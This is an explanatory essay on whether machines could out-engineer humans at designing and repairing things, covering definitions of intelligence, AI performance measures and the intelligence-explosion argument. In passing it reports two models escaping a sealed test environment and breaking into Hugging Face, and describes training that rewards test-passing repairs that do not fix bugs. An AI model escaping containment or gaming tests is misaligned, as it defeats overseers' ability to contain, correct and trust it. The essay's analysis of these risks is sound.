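# Could machines become more intelligent than humans at making and repairing things?

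## The claim and its parts

Making and repairing means designing, building, diagnosing and restoring things that have to work, whether programs, products or machines. Tools have always helped with this work, but people decided what to make, worked out why it broke and judged whether the repair had held. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to take over some of these tasks, first in software, and some of their developers expect machines to become better than humans at all of them.

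People hold roughly four views on this question. Some expect machines to surpass humans at engineering and then keep improving themselves. Others hold that machines only manipulate symbols without understanding them, so "more intelligent" is the wrong description however good the results. A third group thinks the physical world and human institutions will determine how fast progress happens, because parts, factories and permits take time however intelligent the machine is. Others think the comparison has no single answer, because AI systems have uneven abilities that no one score captures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls these abilities "jagged".

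The question matters to people who worry about catastrophic risk because humans keep some control over machines for as long as the machines need humans to build and repair them. Their concern is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They also fear that self-improving machines could gain abilities faster than anyone can check them. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), a physics professor calls full autonomy in self-improvement "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

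### Three predictions in one

The claim combines three predictions: that machines will surpass humans at making things, at repairing things, and at improving themselves. Few people who make the claim mean all three equally.

Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus is betting on making things, and mostly on designing them. Bezos told a summit in November 2026 that the company wants to build an "artificial general engineer". He said its system takes 12 hours to design analogue chips, radio equipment or valves, work that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months, according to 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*. He also said that Prometheus is not building humanoid robots, so somebody else still has to manufacture what the system designs.

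In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, makes a wider claim. He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then "operate the entire supply chain", from digging minerals to running factories, and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Altman does not mention repair, unless the "etc." at the end of his list covers it, though robots working in mines would presumably need a good deal of it.

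Altman is more careful about self-improvement. Researchers already use AI to speed up AI research, and he calls this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes systems in which humans still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. Full recursive self-improvement would require machines to take over all of those jobs.

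The predictions can come true separately. Self-improvement is a kind of making in which AI produces another AI system. Much of that product is software, so self-improvement could advance far ahead of robots' ability to do manual work. But AI runs on chips housed in buildings where power supplies and cooling pumps fail. Even an AI system that was excellent at rewriting itself would depend on others for repairs if it had no way to get a broken pump replaced without them.

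The question came up incidentally in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which machine progress starts to move beyond its makers' control. Riemer and Peter (2026) disagreed in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. So did the analyst Brian Jackson, who told Fortune (2026) that a singularity would also need AI to set its own goals and to "self-sustain", and that neither had happened. Taken literally, an AI that sustained itself would do its own repairs. The extreme case would be self-sufficient AI, meaning systems and equipment that could maintain and reproduce themselves if no humans were left.

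### The steps, with a pump and a program

To make something, people specify what it has to do, design it, build it and test it. To repair it, they notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. The steps look quite different for a pump that circulates hot water through a block of flats and for a program that prints the tenants' bills.

| Step | Heating pump | Does the pump need hands? | Billing program |
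| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specify | Settle the flow, pressure, noise and price | No | Settle what a bill must show |
| Design | Choose the motor, impeller, seal and bearings | Mostly not | Plan the logic and the data |
| Build | Cast, machine and assemble the parts | Yes | Write the code |
| Test | Run it on a bench, measure flow, look for leaks | Yes | Run it on sample tenants |
| Notice | Radiators go cold, the motor hums | Not with a sensor | The program stops with an error report |
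| Diagnose | Reason from symptoms to causes, take measurements | Partly | Reproduce the crash, find the faulty line |
| Fix | Close the valves, open the casing, swap the part | Yes | Change the line |
| Verify | Run the pump, check for drips the next day | Partly | Rerun the failed case and the older tests |

Diagnosis is the awkward part of the claim. Suppose a motor hums but its shaft does not turn. The hum means that current is reaching the motor, so a blown fuse is unlikely. The remaining possible causes include a seized bearing, grit in the impeller, and a dead starting capacitor (a part that gives some motors the push they need to begin turning). A mechanic switches off the power and tries to turn the shaft by hand. If it spins freely, the capacitor is probably at fault, and if it sticks, the cause is probably the bearing or grit.

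Choosing that test is intellectual work, but doing it takes a hand, and telling a rough bearing from a gritty impeller by feel takes some years of experience. That feel is tacit knowledge, a skill people use but cannot fully put into words. An AI system with no body could still choose the test and ask a tenant to try the shaft. It would then be unclear whether the AI diagnosed the pump alone or together with the tenant, and anyone comparing the AI with a human mechanic has to settle that first.

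Bezos would object that design depends less on book learning than the table suggests. In the talk that 宇航猿 reported, he said that reading a thousand books on gymnastics would leave him a terrible gymnast, and that six great physicists, including Newton, Einstein and Maxwell, would probably have no idea where to begin if they had to build a toaster oven. Theory and engineering work at different levels of detail. But he must mean that text alone can't teach a system to design, not that the system needs a body, since his own company's system designs valves without any hands.

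Every step in repairing the billing program happens inside a computer. The last step is often automatic too, because a set of tests runs and either passes or fails. This makes the repair a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check the result without a person. But no test can settle what the tenants ought to see on their bills, and a program can pass every test its programmers thought of and still print wrong bills in a case they missed, such as February.

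Computing has had both sorts of fault from the start. Maurice Wilkes, who designed Cambridge University's early computer EDSAC, told BBC radio listeners in 1951 that programmers easily make trivial slips, such as forgetting to clear a register before adding up a series of numbers, and that finding them took "a good deal of the time" on any new problem. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, adds that EDSAC, which had 3,000 vacuum tubes, typically ran for only minutes between failures in its early days. Programmers could find a slip by thinking, but someone had to physically replace a dead tube. Wilkes opposed pairing two machines to check each other because more equipment meant more to go wrong.

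### From Butler's letter to Turing's lecture

The idea that machines might overtake their makers is older than computers. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter, recounts that Butler got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony. In the letter he applied evolution to machinery. He wrote that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal had developed, and that people selected them for their usefulness. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

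Butler also saw that machines could be superior to people and still depend on them for repair. The machines would need people to feed them, to attend to them "when they are sick" and to work up their corpses into new machines. If mankind came to an end, they would be as badly off as the people of Britain would be without their animals, or worse. Butler wavers within a single paragraph on whether machines could ever reproduce unaided. He writes that the birth of new machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later that the necessary organs "may be ultimately developed", since people want them and machinery already helps to make machinery. He ends the letter by demanding "war to the death" on every machine, so a reader probably shouldn't take each line as a forecast.

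The mathematician Alan Turing separated thinking from physical skill when he considered how to build an intelligent machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, describes how Turing's 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery* considered a machine with cameras, microphones, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but dropped it as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" more or less without a body could do, and listed tasks that don't need hands, namely games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

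He drew the same boundary in May 1951, in the BBC series that also featured Wilkes. He said a computer could stand in for any other calculating machine, but it "will not replace a bulldozer or a steam-engine or a telescope". Douglas Hartree, the Cambridge physicist who opened the series, was even less willing to call computers brains. Jones quotes him as saying that the machine carries out the programmer's instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking", which is already the view that machines only compute.

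Turing made his boldest forecast at about the same time, on a Manchester radio discussion programme called *The '51 Society*. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose later writing made tacit knowledge famous, was a regular on its panel. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine do their thinking for them. He expected machine thinking, once started, to outstrip human powers before long, because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. At some stage he expected them to take control, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler used the ideas of the 1863 letter. The same line of thought led to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine clever enough to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion".

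Turing also proposed in the lecture that the machine's teacher should have two keys to press, one standing for pleasure and the other for pain. Developers now use something very like those keys as part of training AI.

### How present systems work

Most of the systems in this debate have a language model at the centre, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to do tasks. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight. Training adjusts the weights, and nobody writes the rules for fixing a pump into them.

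Given the words "the motor hums but the shaft does not", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every fragment of a word). In training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. If that word was "turn", the penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to the next stretch of text. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

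The text that language models learn to predict includes repair manuals, bug reports and forum threads about humming motors, so a model that predicts it well will produce plausible diagnoses. Because these can be wrong, developers also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well and weakens outputs that score badly. The score, called a reward, can come from people who compare answers. For code and mathematics, it can also come from a computer.

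For the billing program, training might work like this. A developer supplies the broken code and a set of tests that fails because of the bug. The model writes several dozen different repairs, and a computer runs the tests on each. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make repairs like the ones that passed more probable and repairs like the others less so. The process then repeats with another bug. No human has to read any of this, so it can continue as long as there are problems and chips. The drawback is that the model is rewarded for passing the tests, so a repair that passes them without fixing the bug is rewarded as much as one that fixes it. Repairs to a heating pump are harder to test this way because each trial uses up parts and takes an afternoon, unless a simulation is good enough to replace the pump.

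Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that responded immediately answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and chose coffee. The mechanic with the humming motor works in much the same way but can also go and get more clues.

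Agents close some of that gap. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results until a task is done. The model only produces text. Software around it, which developers call scaffolding, finds commands in that text, carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. To fix the billing program, the model might write a command to open the error report, another to rerun the crash with a single tenant's data, an edit to the faulty line, and a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffolding adds the failure message to the model's input and the loop continues. Through its tools, an agent can reach whatever a computer can reach, which includes everything in the right-hand column of the table but little of the pump.

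Someone or something has to do the physical work on the pump. Older industrial robots repeat movements prescribed by an engineer. A robot policy is a trained model that turns what a robot senses into movements, so the robot can cope with a part lying at a slightly different angle. One way to train it, similar to text prediction, is to record people doing the work and adjust the model's weights until its movements match theirs. RJ Scaringe, who runs the carmaker Rivian and founded the robotics company Mind Robotics, described his version in Big Technology's *Rivian CEO*. Workers in Rivian's plants wear cameras, other cameras film them, and the recordings go to a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The aim is for a person to be able to tell the robot to clean a surface without specifying the motions. The robots have fingernails, and should use them to pick up a credit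 card but use their fingers for a phone.

Training data for physical movements is harder to get than text, because people had already written manuals and forum threads, while someone has to record the movements. Scaringe, who has a commercial interest in selling robots, still thinks that more advanced ones could do all the jobs of the 7,000 people who now work alongside 6,000 robots in a Rivian plant. He expects the transition to take several decades.

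## What "more intelligent" would have to mean

Suppose a landlord with several thousand flats wants to know whether a repair robot controlled by a language model is better than an experienced mechanic. In this imaginary test, each works on 110 broken heating pumps. A hundred of the pumps have familiar faults, such as a seized bearing, and ten have faults that neither the robot nor the mechanic has seen before.

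| | Familiar faults fixed (of 100) | New faults fixed (of 10) | Total fixed (of 110) | Average of the two success rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 95 | 2 | 97 | 57.5% |
| Mechanic | 85 | 7 | 92 | 77.5% |

The machine has the higher total, 97 to 92. But if the owner works out a success rate for each kind of fault and averages the two rates, the mechanic wins by 77.5% to 57.5%. Both calculations are correct. The total counts every pump equally, so the familiar faults dominate it, while the average gives the ten pumps with unusual faults as much weight as the other hundred.

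Whether the machine or the mechanic is better for the owner depends on how often new faults turn up. If new faults make up a share w of all faults, the machine's success rate is 0.95(1 − w) + 0.20w and the mechanic's is 0.85(1 − w) + 0.70w. The two rates are equal when w is one sixth. In the trial only one fault in eleven was new, so the machine did better. An owner who had just installed an unfamiliar model of pump might well see more than one in six, and should keep the mechanic.

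If a failed repair does more than twice as much damage on a new fault as on a familiar one, the mechanic is the better choice even with the trial's mix of faults. The owner would do best to send the machine to the familiar faults and the mechanic to the new ones. That would fix 102 pumps, provided somebody can tell the faults apart in advance, which is already a large part of diagnosis. Ten new faults is also a small sample. If the machine and the mechanic were equally good at new faults, chance alone would put the mechanic this far ahead three or four times in a hundred.

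The owner needs a definition of intelligence to decide whether the machine is more intelligent than the mechanic, because this arithmetic doesn't settle it. The definitions researchers have proposed would lead to different answers.

### Success in every possible environment

The broadest definition comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through psychologists' definitions and noticed that most of them involve somebody succeeding at something in circumstances they could not wholly foresee. In their own version, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By "agent" they mean anything that acts, so a mechanic is one too. They then turned this into a formula:

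Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, a capital upsilon, is the intelligence score. π is the agent, defined as the rule it uses to pick its next action from everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, which takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards. For a mechanic, it could be a cold flat, where the actions include closing valves and opening the casing, the observations are hums and temperatures, and the reward comes when the radiators warm up. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which that total can't exceed 1. Σ is a sum over every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

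K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter needed some weighting because there are infinitely many environments, and they justified this one by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58.

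This is a strange measure for a mechanic. A description of a flat and its pump would surely need more than 1,000 bits, which is only about 125 characters of text, and at 1,000 bits the weight already has some 300 zeros after the decimal point. Fixing the pump perfectly therefore adds practically nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence. They give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it could only play chess, and they rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and tries something random one time in ten. A machine that could repair every pump in the world and do nothing else would presumably score below that program too.

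Legg and Hutter are also unsure how people would score. Much of the human brain is set up for the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the scores, because no program can compute K in general. They say that they have offered a definition and that practical tests are a separate job.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The example of the flats suggests one reason to doubt that appeal, since tenants are just as cold when the fault is complicated. Legg and Hutter also contributed to a recent Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which still uses the measure, though loosely. The report says that the measure isn't meant literally,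 and that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict it to tasks of human interest. But then somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, which is the owner's original problem.

### Learning from little practice

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Skill is the output of that process. Developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a single task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and it may still be no good at anything else. By this definition, a mechanic who fixes most pumps from memory after thirty years' experience is showing skill rather than intelligence, and a language model that had read every repair manual would get little credit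 for reciting one.

Chollet's formula is longer than Legg and Hutter's. Slightly simplified, it is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

The average runs over a chosen range of tasks, such as repairing heating equipment. θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at a task, and ω is the value the assessor puts on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, p(C) is the probability of that course, and Σ is the sum over all such courses. P, for priors, is the share of the solution the system had at the start. E is the relevant new information it received in training, measured on the same scale, and it grows if a slow learner needs things repeated. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution the system still has to supply after combining what it started with and the simplest method that worked in training.

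Suppose an apprentice and a machine both learn to repair a new type of pump to the same standard. For both, P = 0.1 and GD = 0.6. The apprentice gets there with E = 0.3, which gives 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The machine needs E = 1.1, which gives 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. On Chollet's measure, the apprentice is three times as intelligent, even though their repairs are equally good. In the owner's trial, Chollet would care mainly about the ten new faults. The mechanic scored 7 on those and the machine scored 2, so the mechanic would count as more intelligent unless the mechanic had had far more relevant practice.

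If we emphasize learning, the length of a trial also matters. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that earns about 0.2 per round while it experiments for 80 rounds, then 1.0 per round after that. After 100 rounds, the first agent has earned 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on.

Chollet argues that a fair test of intelligence should draw only on what humans are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. This would exclude any test of pump repair, because nobody is born knowing what a capacitor does. The ARC-AGI puzzles do follow the rule, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not intelligence in general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) makes the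 milder objection that efficient learning, though certainly a manifestation of intelligence, is probably not all that people mean by the word. Chollet might not mind, having offered this definition of intelligence as a useful one among several valid ones, though someone who needs a pump repaired would still rather have a mechanic with experience of the problem.

### Results, costs and doing without people

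Engineers can avoid the word "intelligence" and measure results. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has listed the main ways to do this. Most of those that compare AI with people start from two curves, one for the AI and one for the human, showing the score reached at each level of spending. A tester can then compare the scores at a fixed level of spending, or the spending needed to reach a fixed score. A tester can also express what an AI can do as a time horizon, measured in human working time.

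The choice matters because the curves often cross. METR describes a pattern in which agents do better on small budgets and humans do better on large ones. For example, with $20 an agent might have a 50% chance of fixing a fault in the program that prints the tenants' bills, while a programmer would have almost none. With $2,000, the agent might reach only 70% and the programmer 95%. METR calls the budget at which their chances are equal the expenditure horizon, and here it lies somewhere between those two amounts. If the agent does better at every budget, there is no such point, and testers have to use how many times more the human costs instead.

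Success rates also understate the importance of the last few percentage points. One remedy is to count "nines of reliability", or −log10(1 − p) for a success rate p. This gives 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%, so going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 90% to 99%. A hospital would want several nines, though one may be enough for a landlord.

Repeated attempts complicate things further. Another measure on METR's list divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, so an agent that succeeds one time in ten at $2 per attempt costs $20 per success. That is cheap for a software repair, provided tests can identify the attempt that worked. Repeated attempts at repairing a pump are riskier, because a failed one might cause a flood.

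Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks on the blog Planned Obsolescence how much a sector's output would fall if all the people in it stopped work. So far, the answer has been 100% in every major sector. Farm yields would probably drop by well over 90% without modern machinery, but without people the machinery would sit idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

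Cotra describes three stages in machines replacing people in a sector. The sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can only agree with the computer or make its play worse.

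Suppose people and machines in a city together repair 1,000 pumps a week. If no pumps would get repaired without the people, the trade has not reached adequacy, however good its diagnostic software is. If the machines alone could repair 30, the trade has reached adequacy. If the machines alone could repair 400 and the people alone only 300, it is past parity. If the machines alone could repair 1,050, it has reached supremacy.

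These stages depend on more than intelligence. A machine that was brilliant at diagnosing faults but had no hands would leave the repair trade short of adequacy. Cotra's scale therefore suits people who worry about control, because it tracks how much machines still need humans, but it is a poor guide to whether humans or machines are the better engineers. It is also hard to apply, because nobody would hand a sector over to machines that could barely run it, so machines could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks AI research hasn't reached adequacy yet, because agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but admits that this is "not entirely obvious". Most physical repairs fall under AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants that AI runs on, which Cotra assesses separately from AI research.

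Forecasts depend heavily on the exact threshold. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which a leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Cotra writes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing a definition like this can easily double or triple the forecast.

### The case against any single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and they can't. Calculators are better than any human at arithmetic. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways.

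Kelly also argues from engineering that a designer can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The argument is particularly good for repair, because a lathe is more precise than any hand but can't look behind a washing machine for a leak.

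Some AI researchers deny that even humans have general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it, because programs that play far better are no longer hard to write. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best for every problem. They add that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has next to none for each. On these grounds they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable. They call Chollet's inconsistent, since Chollet concedes that human intelligence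 is general only in a limited sense.

One of the four authors, Yann LeCun, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, The Decoder reported, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis argues that a brain, like a universal computer, could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That seems right, but it matters less than it sounds, because nobody wants most of the other problems solved.

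Plain performance measures face a similar objection. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay about time horizons, questions whether hours of human work can serve as a common unit for every kind of difficulty. Discovering the laws of electromagnetism, for example, was hard in a different way from debugging code for an afternoon.

Two computer scientists have answered Kelly directly. Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, used an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs the separate skills of running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten, because each of them is better at every part of it. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, thinks that a machine wouldn't even need to be better than humans on every dimension. Chimpanzees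 probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could say that humans are smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees' survival depends on human choices.

Neither example quite fits the pumps, where the machine is significantly better at some faults and worse at others. But the owner doesn't need a universal scale. Squirrels and calculators are hard to compare because they do different things, while the machine and the mechanic do the same job, and anyone can feel whether a radiator is warm. Kelly is still right that even a single trade has more than one dimension, and that someone has to decide how much each one counts. For the owner, that depends mostly on which faults actually turn up and how much damage they do.

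Goldfeder and colleagues themselves make comparisons of this limited kind. They propose replacing general intelligence as a goal with AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do.

Kelly's claim about trade-offs also looks weaker now. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it. A generalist can evidently match many specialists, at least on set tasks.

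### What a fair comparison has to state

GDPval also shows why the tasks come first. Hundreds of experts worked to make its tasks realistic, but Epoch AI points out that AI's effect on the economy stayed muted after models had caught up with the experts. Matching an expert on set tasks evidently falls short of doing the expert's job. One reason, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no measure of success that a computer could score. For repair, a fair comparison should state how many of the faults are new and how much training each side has had on the rest.

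A comparison of humans and machines should also specify which tools each side may use. A mechanic can do more with a thermal camera and the manufacturer's diagrams than with only a spanner. Genewein and colleagues point out that if any tool were allowed, humans could win any contest by first building a superintelligence and then asking it to do the task, so they restrict the humans in their own comparison to the technology of 2010. An owner deciding whom to hire doesn't need that restriction and should let both sides use whatever they would have on the job. If the mechanic brings an AI system, the owner would have to test the two together as well as each alone.

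Whether a machine counts as more intelligent than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" to mean one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, and does it perhaps ten times faster. The median person can't repair a heating pump, so a machine could match the median at that and be no use to the pump's owner. The best mechanic in the country is also an unfair standard if the owner could never hire them. A machine that repairs pumps should be compared with a single person, but one that designs airliners should be compared with a large team, because an airliner is the work of thousands of people.

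Knowledge of the particular job counts as well as skill. A mechanic who has looked after the same building for a decade knows which tenant's radiator always sticks. METR measures AI time horizons against people with little context, such as new hires or remote contractors, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon may be unable to do what someone who knows the place does in eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that horizons also differ by a large factor depending on the field and on whose completion times are used.

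Finally, the results should be checked by someone who will have to live with them. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs they reviewed from recent AI agents, even though those repairs had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A mended pump can also start dripping overnight, so the owner should wait a week before counting which repairs have held.

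## The case that machines will out-engineer people and then improve themselves

I. J. Good, who had worked on Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War, gave this view its standard argument. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument takes only a couple of sentences, but it is easier to check as a list:

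1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
3. It therefore surpasses any person at designing machines.
4. People managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer can design a better machine.
5. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can design a better one again, and so on.

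Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first three steps are hard to fault, since design requires little physical work. Step 4 has a gap because Good compares the machine with any one person, but large teams build AI systems. A machine that outperforms each member of a team may still not outperform the team as a whole. People who accept the argument usually reply that many copies of the machine could work together.

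Step 5 is weaker. Good left it implicit, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, that one designs another that is 25% better, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is ever more than about 2.4 times as good as the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later turned Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) points out that the proof assumes more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects to Good's "unquestionably" for much the same reason. If ideas get harder to find, progress could slow down even if a machine took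 over all of AI research.

### A machine that is good only at AI research

Good's machine had to beat people at everything, but a machine that beat them only at AI research might be enough, because AI research can produce better AI researchers. Such a machine could be very bad at making and repairing pumps at first. It would build successors that were better at research, and they could eventually work on pumps too.

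AI research may also be one of the easier jobs to automate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies have more data on their own work than on anyone else's, and a strong commercial reason to automate it first.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks AI research needs less brilliance than people might expect. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) says it is mostly more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Occasionally somebody has an idea like the transformer, but the rest of the time researchers make a working system bigger, fix what breaks and make it bigger again, which is largely repair work. Clark concludes that even rather uncreative AI systems could improve themselves, though more slowly than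 creative ones.

When Clark wrote this in May 2026, there were few signs that AI could be creative. Mathematicians had tried a Google system on about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which they found mildly interesting. By November, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is best at, because both have plenty of easy advances left for anyone persistent enough to find them.

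Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI systems could therefore keep making AI cheaper to train without getting much better at plumbing, especially if plumbing depends on data that nobody has collected.

The loop could also stall inside AI research. Suppose half the computing used in training goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to zero, training would still need half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", and it would end unless AI also learned to improve the second process.

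### Copies, speed and shared skill

Training a mechanic takes years. A mechanic who works out what a new fault sounds like can describe it to other mechanics, but they will still need practice to recognise it. If developers train a repair machine to recognise the fault, they can copy its new weights to every other machine of the same design in minutes.

Yampolskiy lists more than a dozen such advantages. Software doesn't sleep, it can hold expert knowledge of every published field, and its owners can enlarge its memory. Copies of one system can work towards a common goal with little management, and might share memories and skills directly. Patel wrote in January 2025 that people were overlooking these collective advantages, which "have nothing to do with raw IQ". Good thought the machines of his time were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people had more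 imagination (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

Faster hardware alone could matter a good deal. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, imagined software that matched a human and never improved itself. If the chip speed available at a given price kept doubling every year, the same software would run about 1,000 times as fast after ten years for the same price. It could then read a book in a second and finish a college course in ten minutes.

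Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI systems one company could run as researchers. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day, while AI companies currently employ a few thousand researchers each. Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million, and they assume that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current ones.

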